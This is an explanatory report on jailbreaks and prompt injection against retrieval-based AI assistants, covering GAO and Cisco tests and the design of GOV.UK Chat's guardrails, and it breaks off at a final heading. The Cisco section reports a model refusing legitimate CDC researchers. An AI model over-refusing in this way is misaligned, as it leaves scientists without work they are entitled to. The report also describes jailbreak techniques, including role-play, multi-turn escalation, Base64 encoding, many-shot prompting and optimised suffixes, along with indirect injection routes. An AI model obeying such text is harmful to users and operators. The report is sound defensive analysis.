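# Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection Against Retrieval-Based AI Assistants

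## How a retrieval-based assistant builds an answer, and where it can be attacked

A large language model writes answers by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. On its own, it can draw only on what it learned in training, so many organisations that offer an AI assistant to customers or staff add a search step. The system fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model answers from them. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and a research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced it in 2020. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG's security problems, the design is meant to reduce plausible but wrong answers and outdated knowledge.

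The operator of an assistant normally prohibits some answers. A bank, for example, does not want its help desk assistant to explain how to launder money or to quote an interest rate the bank does not offer. People get around these prohibitions mainly through jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer or operator has prohibited. A prompt injection is text that reaches the model and overrides the instructions it should be following. Retrieval lets many more people attempt prompt injection, because someone who has never opened the assistant can get text to the model by writing something that the search will find.

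### From documents to an answer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) illustrates the design with the example of a user asking a financial assistant for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator assembles a corpus, the collection of documents from which the assistant retrieves. Suppose it holds ACME's earnings announcements. Software splits each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. Mu and colleagues explain that chunk size is a compromise. A very long chunk surrounds the relevant figure with pages of other text, while a very short one may separate the figure from the heading that gives its quarter. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages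 with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

When the question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too. A component called the retriever scores the chunks against it, often by cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a chunk *c*:

similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' lengths. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With made-up two-number embeddings, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a chunk on quarterly results at (0.8, 0.6), and 0.60 against a chunk on ACME's new offices at (1, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The retriever keeps the *k* best chunks (the "top *k*"), and in many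 systems a second model re-orders the candidates more carefully before the final selection.

In the last step, the system joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, here to be a helpful and concise financial assistant), the chosen chunks and the user's question into one text. The model writes its answer as a continuation of that text, using both the chunks and what it learned in training.

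The score measures only how close a passage is in meaning to the query, not who wrote it, whether it is true, or whether it contains an instruction. Anyone who can add a document to the corpus can therefore try to get its passages into the top *k*.

Other parts of the pipeline are also vulnerable, and Mu and colleagues sort the threats by stage. While the operator is building the database, an attacker can plant documents. At the retriever, small changes to a text can shift its rank, and someone who obtains the stored embeddings can partly reconstruct the original passages, so leaked embeddings may expose the documents. At the generation stage, an attacker can sometimes infer from the answers whether a particular record is in the corpus. NIST adds a risk in how the finished answer is handled. If the chat window automatically loads any image the answer links to, an attacker can use the image's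 web address to send private data out. Planted data is the most studied topic in RAG security, accounting for 28.4% of the literature by Mu and colleagues' count.

### The assistant that claimed to be a gerbil

An accident in June 2024 shows most of this happening without an attacker. A Twitter user with the handle deepfates was building a RAG demonstration and used the documentation for LLM, a command-line tool for running language models, as the corpus. Simon Willison, a software developer who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection" in 2022, maintains the tool. When asked about the meaning of life, the demonstration addressed its reader as "dear human", introduced itself as a witty gerbil, and compared the search for meaning to the search for a perfect combination of snacks.

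In *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, Willison (2024) traced the gerbil to the release notes for version 0.4. He had included two sample commands and their output in those notes to demonstrate an option for continuing an earlier conversation. He used the first command to tell a model to pretend to be a gerbil, and the second to ask the gerbil for its views on snacks.

A programming tool's documentation does not cover the meaning of life, so a keyword search might well have returned nothing. An embedding search always returns something, because it ranks every chunk and returns the top ones, however poor the match. The chatty gerbil passage was evidently the closest match in the corpus. The system pasted it in beside the user's question, and the model answered as the gerbil. The published output does not show whether the model was following the sample command or imitating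 the gerbil's printed replies, which were in the same passage. Willison classes the episode as an accidental indirect prompt injection.

The retriever supplied an irrelevant passage, and the model then treated a quoted example as if it applied to the current conversation. An operator can reduce the first fault by discarding chunks that score below a minimum, which would probably have excluded the gerbil passage. This would do little against a deliberate attacker, who will write a passage that scores well.

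### No enforced boundary between instructions and data

The second fault is harder to fix. The model receives the assembled text as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. Developers add special tags to label each part as the operator's instructions, the user's message, or material from a search or other tool. Training teaches the model to rank these parts, so that it may use a retrieved page to inform its answer but should not follow instructions in it. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the model's architecture prevents a sentence in a retrieved page from influencing it exactly as a sentence from the user would.

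In experiments reported in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the way a passage sounded affected the model's internal state far more than its role label did. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag it was processing. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. The researchers then ran it on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own step-by-step reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text.

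The same measure also correlates with whether attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as write) send out a private file. The success rate rose from 2% in the group where the classifier found the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% in the group where it found the most. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of a cause. One of their attacks inserts text that imitates a model's private reasoning. When they reworded this text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Willison (2026) highlighted this result in his comment on the paper because the two versions mean the same thing to a human reader.

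Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack familiar to security specialists. Applications use SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. In both attacks, the attacker supplies data and the system executes it. NIST also describes the flaw in language models as similar to the one behind SQL injection.

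In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C, does not dispute that the symptoms are alike, but argues that the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the application sends the database a query with blanks and supplies the visitor's words separately as values for the blanks. The database engine never interprets those values as commands, whatever they contain, because it keeps what it executes separate from what it stores or looks up. A language model lacks this separation because, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can tell the model which part is data, or train it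 to favour the operator's text, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate data from instructions.

David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. A developer who thinks of this as SQL injection will look for a patch, apply something that resembles one, and treat the problem as solved. David C would rather developers use another idea from computer security, the "confused deputy", which is a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them on their behalf. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, so designers should limit the harm the confusion can do. He endorses the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, an assistant would have no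 access to the user's private files while summarising a stranger's email.

The NCSC argues from how the models work that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* noted that independent researchers and some AI companies had been making much the same point. The measurements by Ye and colleagues support the claim for the models they tested, but they cannot rule out that a future training method will do better. Whether the problem has a solution remains open.

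### Four classes of attack, and a dispute over names

The gerbil passage entered the model's input through a document. Hostile text can also arrive through the question box, and it does not have to contain an instruction. Four terms cover the possibilities.

A jailbreak is defined by the output it produces. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, gives harmful content and leaked personal information as typical results. Techniques range from elaborate role play to disguised wording.

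Direct prompt injection is text typed by the user that overrides the operator's instructions. The result may be harmless in itself, as when a user gets a tax assistant to recite its system prompt or write a sonnet.

In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the assistant reads later, such as a web page, an email or a CV, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or operator.

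Corpus poisoning means planting documents that the retriever will select and that will change the answer, whether or not they contain instructions. According to Mu and colleagues, a planted text must both be close enough to the target question to enter the top *k* and, once there, outweigh what the model learned in training. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the variant without instructions. If a planted page gives a wrong interest rate, a model that repeats it is answering from the documents, as its designers intended.

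Authors agree fairly well on what "indirect" means, but not on what "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" mean. Willison (2024) argued in March of that year that the two are different things. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else, whereas jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. Someone who talks a bare model, with no application around it, into giving prohibited advice has therefore jailbroken it but has not carried out a prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, instead calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description tied prompt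 injection closely to jailbreaks, and that the 2025 version distinguishes direct from indirect attacks more clearly and includes examples involving RAG.

NIST has tried to compromise. In January 2024 Willison complained that its earlier report had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The March 2025 edition uses a broader category, "direct prompting attack", for any attack that the system's main user types. Within it, a jailbreak is an attempt to get around restrictions on output, and a direct prompt injection places the user's instructions after more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. One input can be both. NIST also counts poisoning a RAG system's documents as a kind of indirect injection, since both require "resource control", the ability to alter material that the model will read.

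This disagreement matters in practice because a supplier who reports resistance to "prompt injection" may have tested only whether users can extract dangerous content, which reveals little about how the assistant handles hostile documents. Responsibility for the two attacks also differs. OWASP says that preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms, and much of that work falls to the company that built the model. The operator chooses which documents the assistant reads and what it may do with them.

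For an operator it is often more useful to sort attacks by who writes the hostile text.

| Who writes the hostile text | Where it enters | Class of attack | Output sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The question box | Jailbreak | Harmful or otherwise prohibited content |
| User | The question box | Direct prompt injection | The system prompt, private text from retrieved documents, answers outside the assistant's task |
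| Outsider | An email, CV or web page that the assistant reads | Indirect prompt injection | A slanted summary, a link to a fraudulent site, the user's data sent elsewhere |
| Outsider | A public source that the operator copies into the corpus | Corpus poisoning | A false answer to a chosen question |
| Insider | A shared folder, internal wiki or ticket system | Corpus poisoning or indirect prompt injection | False guidance to colleagues, or data that the insider has no right to open |

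The victim differs from row to row. When the user is the attacker, the operator is embarrassed and third parties may be harmed. NIST points out that when an outsider plants the text, the person harmed is often the user, who asked an ordinary question. An insider poses a different problem, because a rule that admits only documents from within the organisation blocks outsiders but still admits the insider's document.

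### Undesirable output and the attack success rate

An undesirable output is any answer that the operator prohibits, so the definition depends on the assistant. A hospital may want its assistant to state the maximum dose of a drug, while a bank will not. Most undesirable outputs fall into five categories. Harmful output helps someone to injure others or themselves. Off-topic output falls outside the assistant's task. False output misstates a fact. Deceptive output steers the reader towards something that serves the attacker, such as a fake log-in page. Output can also reveal private data from the retrieved documents, the conversation or the system prompt. Extracting private data may take very little skill. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset, and it notes that a user can sometimes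 extract text from a confidential document just by asking for it. An attacker may also want to stop the assistant from answering at all, which NIST treats as an attack on availability. It describes planted instructions that give the model a long, pointless task or tell it that it may not use its search function.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted:

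attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

The formula is simple, but deciding what goes into it is hard, starting with what counts as "successful". In one experiment, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction. They made 100 attempts and counted a success only when the agent uploaded a private file to a remote server. An upload can be verified objectively, but deciding whether a paragraph of advice is harmful enough to count takes judgement. Testers often leave that decision to a judge model, a second language model that reads and marks the answers. A stricter judge gives a lower rate for the same answers.

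The choice of attack changes the success rate even more. In that experiment, ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against most of the models and in 26% against the weakest. Adding the imitation of the model's reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% for every model. An attack success rate therefore applies to one attack on one system, and a low rate may only mean that the tester's attack was poor. Averages can also hide large differences between models. On 313 harmful requests typed into a chat, the same technique averaged about 60% across six OpenAI models from 2025, but the three GPT-5 models ranged from 17% to 52% while the other three exceeded 80%.

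If none of 100 independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers can also generally try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are seldom independent, because attackers learn from failures and defenders may notice them.

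For planted documents the rate is a product of two others, which correspond to the two conditions that Mu and colleagues describe:

attack success rate = P(retrieved) × P(wanted output, given retrieval)

If the retriever selects a hostile document for 90% of the target questions, and the document changes half of the resulting answers, the attack succeeds on 45% of the questions. Some tests skip the search and paste the hostile passage directly into the model's input. These tests measure how the model handles the passage, but not how often a real retriever would select it.

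## How jailbreaks work: the GAO and Cisco tests of 2026

An assistant built on a commercial language model inherits the refusals that the model's developer trained into it. In 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past such refusals in four of the most widely used chatbots and obtained plans for violent attacks. Researchers at the networking company Cisco obtained information about biological weapons from three of the same four. Both teams succeeded in large part because of how developers teach a model to refuse.

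### How developers train refusals

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web. At this stage it rarely refuses anything. Asked how to pick a lock, it writes whatever would plausibly follow that question on a web page, which is often an answer.

Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. They start by showing it sample requests with good replies, and adjust it so that those replies become more probable. Most of the samples teach it to follow instructions, while some pair a prohibited request with a polite refusal. Next, the model writes several replies to the same request, and people or another model rank them. A refusal ranks above a helpful reply when the developer prohibits the request, and below it when the request is innocent. From these rankings the developer builds a scoring function, called the reward,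 and adjusts the model to score well on it. In a common version, this training maximises the average value of

reward(*x*, *y*) − β × log(P_new(*y* | *x*) / P_old(*y* | *x*))

Here *x* is the request and *y* is the reply. P_old is the probability that the model gave the reply before this stage, and P_new is the probability it gives now. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers include it because a model trained on the reward alone can write odd text that scores well. The penalty also preserves many of the model's earlier habits, including that of continuing a text in the manner the text has set up.

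Safety training gives the model a tendency to refuse requests like those it was trained to refuse, not a list of forbidden topics to check. Rewording a request can therefore make a refusal less probable. The opening of the reply also matters a great deal, because the model writes the rest as a continuation of it. The model usually goes on to refuse if the reply begins with an apology, and to answer if it begins by agreeing.

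### Two causes of failure

*Jailbroken*, a 2023 study by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, gave the best-known account of why this training fails. It examined early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, which newer models have long since replaced, and proposed two causes.

Competing objectives arise because the developer trains one model to do several things: continue text fluently, follow the user's instructions, and refuse prohibited requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict. For example, a model will normally obey a harmless instruction to begin every reply with an enthusiastic phrase. If that instruction comes with a prohibited question, following it conflicts with refusing. Once the model has written the phrase, its training to continue text fluently also favours an answer, because a refusal rarely follows such an opening.

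Mismatched generalisation arises because the initial training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training. A model may have learned to read a format or language in which it saw hardly any examples of refusal. Wei and his co-authors showed this with Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could decode and answer a request written in Base64 that it would have refused in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was much less vulnerable because it could not reliably read the encoded text, so GPT-4's greater ability had created the weakness. They concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, and that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

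Three years later, both kinds of technique still worked on much stronger models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO's report lists methods including role-play, requests in Base64 or ciphers, and harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones. Developers had known about all of these by 2023.

Research on role confusion by Ye and colleagues complicates the account. Their attack mostly stopped working once they removed its imitation of a model's private reasoning, although the argument stayed the same. Competing objectives cannot easily explain this, since the request and the prohibition were the same in both versions. Mismatched generalisation could explain it if the safety training contained too few such imitations, but almost any successful attack can be described afterwards as something the training did not cover. The two causes are therefore more useful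 for deciding where to look for weaknesses than for predicting whether a particular attack will work.

### The main techniques

**Role-play and false context.** The attacker puts the request inside a story, asks the model to speak as a character with no rules, or claims a job that would make the request legitimate. This mainly exploits competing objectives, because developers train models to stay in character and to accept the user's account of a situation.

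False context also works because the model has no way to check it. A public health scientist and an impostor can type the same words. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A model trained to distrust such claims will turn away more impostors, but also more scientists.

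**Gradual multi-turn pressure.** The attacker spreads the request over several messages, each of which looks acceptable by itself. Someone who wanted a bank's assistant to write a political speech might start by asking about banking regulation, then ask which politicians shaped it. They could later ask for a paragraph in the style of one of those politicians and then a longer version, so that by the end the model is extending its own earlier answers.

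Both causes probably contribute. The model's aim of staying consistent with the conversation competes with its aim of refusing, and safety training made up largely of single requests would cover long conversations poorly. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* that checks on individual messages also miss these attacks because the unsafe intent is spread across the conversation. They give the example of Crescendo (Russinovich and colleagues, 2024), an attack in which the conversation starts benignly and escalates.

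The team, from the security company Zscaler, built a detector that encodes each turn separately and then examines how the turns relate. On 14,038 test conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. When the researchers replaced the part that relates the turns with a simple average, detection became significantly worse. This supports their explanation, because an average keeps the content of the turns but discards their order. The detector reads only the latest 24 turns, so it doesn't process the opening steps of a longer conversation together with the latest ones.

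**Encoding and translation.** The attacker writes the request in a form that the model can read but in which it has seen few refusals, such as Base64, a simple cipher or another human language. This is a clear case of mismatched generalisation. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST programme. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around safeguards. Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The web holds a lot of Russian text, so the model probably knew the language well but had seen too few safety examples in it.

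**Many-shot jailbreaking**, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, exploits a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. The attacker fills a long prompt with demonstrations of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse, and puts the real request at the end. According to Hu and colleagues, the long history biases the model towards compliance. The objective of continuing a pattern competes with the objective of refusing, and adding examples strengthens the pattern. Developers have made their models accept longer prompts so that people can supply more documents, but this also leaves more room for the attack.

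**Automatically optimised text.** Here a program searches for wording that works. In the method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker appends a string of tokens to the request and changes it repeatedly to make an agreeing reply more probable. For a request *x*, the program looks for the string *s* that maximises

P(agreeing opening | *x*, *s*)

The resulting string is often meaningless to a human reader. The method exploits competing objectives by targeting the first words of the reply. It also exploits mismatched generalisation, because safety training contains little text resembling these strings. The search requires access to a model's internal calculations, which anyone who downloads an open model has. Some of the strings work on other models, so an attacker can develop one on a downloaded model and try it on a commercial one.

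Other programs need only the target's replies. PAIR, from 2023, has one language model propose a prompt, read the target's answer, and write an improved version. TAP, from the same year, tries several revisions at once and continues with the most promising. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, a short explainer that preceded the covert tests, describes attacks of this type, which modify and evaluate new phrasings until one succeeds. These programs often rediscover role-play or false context on their own, so they mainly add persistence, since they can try again after a refusal with little extra effort.

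### GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI tools. The investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving an explosive device and mass casualties, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

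GAO places the tests in spring 2026, and Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) gives the month as May. The developers did not know about the tests. GAO published its report on 18 November without the prompts it used, and did not disclose which platform produced each plan.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms produced information that someone could use in an attack, each in less than 12 hours of testing. In every case the investigators first triggered safeguards, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, and then got around them with common techniques. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four platforms suggested a location for an attack and three suggested a time.

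People graded GAO's results, whereas large jailbreak tests usually rely on a judge model, which makes errors of its own. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and called them "largely viable" despite some mistakes. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a platform had overlooked, and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. The investigators modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help with planning, and did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

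The 100% success rate in GAO's four tests is nearly useless as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed. Even if the tests were independent and each had the same chance of success, four out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47%, at the 95% confidence level. GAO agreed with Anthropic, Claude's developer, that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results do not support comparisons among platforms. The rate also depends on GAO's decision to count each campaign, which lasted hours, as one test. If GAO had counted individual messages, every refusal would have lowered the rate. The results are still strong evidence that a persistent person using known techniques could get past the safeguards of each of these four products in spring 2026.

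### The developers' replies

The companies did not deny that testers could extract dangerous material. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system through misrepresentation, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic also asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps use them to strengthen its safeguards.

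Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had not shown any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO concedes that the information was not new, but maintains that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. To support that comparison, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators doing the same task without a chatbot. International Business Times UK reports that the agency acknowledged the value of a controlled comparison and said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. GAO therefore measured only the "hours," not the "weeks or months." This weakens the conclusion about national security much more than the conclusion about jailbreaks, since the refusals failed whether or not a search engine would have worked as well.

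OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk reports that the investigators did combine the platforms' responses with outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the method and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

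OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. It reported that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, though nobody outside the company verified this. Improvement is plausible, but replaying old requests favours the new model because GAO's investigators were probing for ways around the refusals they met in the spring. Someone attacking Astra would adapt to Astra's own refusals.

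Google, which makes Gemini, also said that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, including training and moderation. It added that GAO had used a paid US account, which the company considers lower risk and moderates under different rules, according to Raw Story. If so, the Grok result may not apply to free accounts or accounts outside the US.

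One platform suspended an investigator's account, but only after the test had ended. Two platforms removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Such suspensions and deletions can limit what a user does next, but they do not take back an answer the user has already read.

### Cisco's five-turn test

Citing the Wall Street Journal, Constantin reported in July 2026 that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. They used gradual pressure to steer each conversation around the model's restrictions until the model gave information about biological weapons. Attack success rates reached 88%, and no model blocked every attack.

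The 88% figure is the worst result, not the typical one, and it measures something different from GAO's result. GAO's investigators could combine techniques over several hours, while the Cisco researchers needed no more than five messages from the user. Only a very strict limit on conversation length could stop an attack that short.

OpenAI had rated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk, so Cisco's result is hard to attribute to neglect of the subject. At least one developer's safeguards were already strict enough to block CDC researchers doing legitimate work. When a product refuses real scientists but answers patient attackers, making it refuse more often would help only if the extra refusals fell mainly on the attackers. A check on single messages cannot easily achieve that, because scientists and attackers may send identical messages for several turns.

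### What carries over to a RAG assistant

Many RAG assistants run on the models that GAO and Cisco tested, or on closely related ones. If an operator adds no safeguards to the developer's refusals, someone who can jailbreak the chatbot has a good chance of jailbreaking the assistant. But neither test involved an operator's assistant, with its own system prompt, corpus and topic limits, so the success rates do not apply to such assistants.

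An operator can make the attacks harder by using the system prompt to restrict the assistant to one task. Guardrails can also block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user, as the tests of GOV.UK Chat will show. An assistant that treats every question as a new conversation is harder to pressure gradually, although a user can still paste an invented history into a single message.

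Other differences put the operator at a disadvantage. A retrieved document adds text that the developer may not have anticipated in safety training, and an experiment at Bloomberg showed that retrieval can weaken refusals. GAO encountered suspensions and deletions on consumer chat services, and a company that rents the model for its own product cannot assume that it gets the same checks. Operators may also stay on an older model for months after the developer releases a safer one, because switching means testing the whole assistant again, and OpenAI's results with Astra do not apply to those still running GPT-5.

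The prohibitions also differ. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons, which nearly every operator wants to block, but not to know that a particular bank forbids its assistant to give tax advice or write political speeches. The model gets rules of that kind only from the system prompt, so if a user overrides the prompt, no trained refusal remains to block the request. An operator therefore has to test its own assistant to know whether its rules hold.

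## GOV.UK Chat: a government assistant and 508 jailbreak attempts

The UK government has tested its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, with the public and published much of its design. The assistant answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services using the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), began the project in 2023 and released the assistant in the GOV.UK phone app in spring 2026. During two earlier pilots, the team counted 508 jailbreak attempts and reported that the guardrails on questions and answers had stopped all of them.

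### How a question becomes an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages. According to DSIT's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, software removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with content unsuited to a chatbot. The system then splits the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks.

When a user sends a question, a simple pattern check rejects it if it contains a phone number, email address or card number. For example, the check treats sixteen digits in a row as a bank card number. This helps keep users from giving away their own data, but it misses personal details that have no fixed format, such as names, and does nothing against jailbreaks.

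*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation, describes an input guardrail against jailbreaks that sends the user's question to a language model and gets back a pass or a fail. It can stop an attack that is recognisable from its wording, such as a demand to see the system prompt. If it examines only the latest message, it will be less effective against gradual pressure spread over several messages.

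A question router then limits what the assistant will discuss. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that a language model identifies what the user wants and picks a response from a fixed set. The router handles greetings differently from requests for advice, and passes only questions suited to GOV.UK guidance to the search. It can reject a request for a political speech as off-topic without detecting an attack. A user has to disguise the request as a question about public services to get past the router.

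For questions that get this far, the retriever finds the closest chunks and re-orders them, giving more weight to some types of document. Anthropic's Claude then writes an answer, under instructions to use only the retrieved guidance and ignore what it learned in training. Official guidance contains little that an attacker would want, so this restriction makes a harmful answer less likely. But a user who overrides the instructions may still draw on what the model learned in training.

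Finally, an output guardrail sends the answer to a language model with a numbered list of rules on topics such as personal data, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric. The model returns the numbers of any rules the answer breaks, and the user sees the answer only if it breaks none. Because this check examines the answer, it can stop the result of an attack that nobody has seen before. It is less suited to catching a wrong tax deadline, because an answer with the wrong date looks much like a correct answer.

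For a jailbreak to reach the user's screen, it has to get through all of these steps:

P(jailbreak) = P(question passes the input checks) × P(model complies, given that) × P(answer passes the output check, given both)

If each of the three probabilities were 10%, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. But the layers may share weaknesses. In October 2025 DSIT listed one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing questions, writing answers and checking them, so wording that causes an error at one stage could cause another at the next. If the output check missed half of the prohibited answers that reached it, rather than 10%, one attempt in 200 would succeed.

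### Why the user is the main attacker

An outsider has almost no way to plant text in this corpus. The search index receives pages only from GOV.UK's own publishing system, which sends it a copy of each page a department publishes or updates. The assistant does not search the wider web or read anyone's email. An outsider would have to break into the publishing system or get an official to publish the hostile text.

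Malicious instructions could still reach GOV.UK Chat through the pages it retrieves. An official might quote a member of the public on a guidance page, or a page that warns about scams might reproduce a fraudulent message, much as Willison's release notes reproduced the gerbil text. Someone with publishing rights could also plant text deliberately, although colleagues might notice it on the public website. These routes are much harder to exploit than those into an assistant that reads incoming email, so the user typing the question is the person most able to attack GOV.UK Chat.

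That person can gain little, because the corpus holds public guidance and the assistant makes no decisions and takes no actions. A jailbreak would not give access to anyone's tax record. The most likely harm is a dangerous, offensive or false answer given in the government's name. "Reputational safety" is one of the six criteria the Government Digital Service uses to judge each version.

Government rules require new source code to be open, but *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) records the team's decision to publish the program without its prompts. Jailbreak testing had shown that reading the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The team also worried about how the prompts would look, because they contain inflammatory language as examples of what the assistant should not do. Keeping the prompts secret makes attacks harder, but it does not protect against someone who extracts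 them or guesses their main rules.

### What the testers found

*Output guardrails* (2024), a design decision from July of that year, explains that the developers added the output guardrail because early red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, had exposed several problems. They did not believe they could solve these by rewording the prompts. They considered a separate model call for each rule, which would have been easier to inspect but slower and more expensive. They also considered training a model for the job. With the pilot's deadline approaching, they chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked every rule at once, and accepted that such a complicated prompt might sometimes fail.

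That November, as the first pilot began, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reported that internal testing had produced jailbreaks. The team had since strengthened the guardrails with help from the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The team said that a jailbreak "remains a possibility", but that people using the assistant in everyday ways were very unlikely to see harmful content.

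Red teaming with both bodies continued. In September 2025 the assistant also had an IT Health Check, a security assessment that included testing its defences against jailbreaks. DSIT reports that AISI and the health check's testers both found the assistant resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. The department does not give the number of attempts or successes for either assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the testers tried or how close they came to succeeding.

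According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a public pilot on the web, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a four-week public pilot in the app. The two pilots together had 508 jailbreak attempts, or about one question in 52, a surprisingly high share for a service that explains childcare support and income tax. In a written parliamentary answer in March 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra likewise said that the system had prevented every attempt in the app pilot, which took place in October 2025.

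### What no successes in 508 attempts can support

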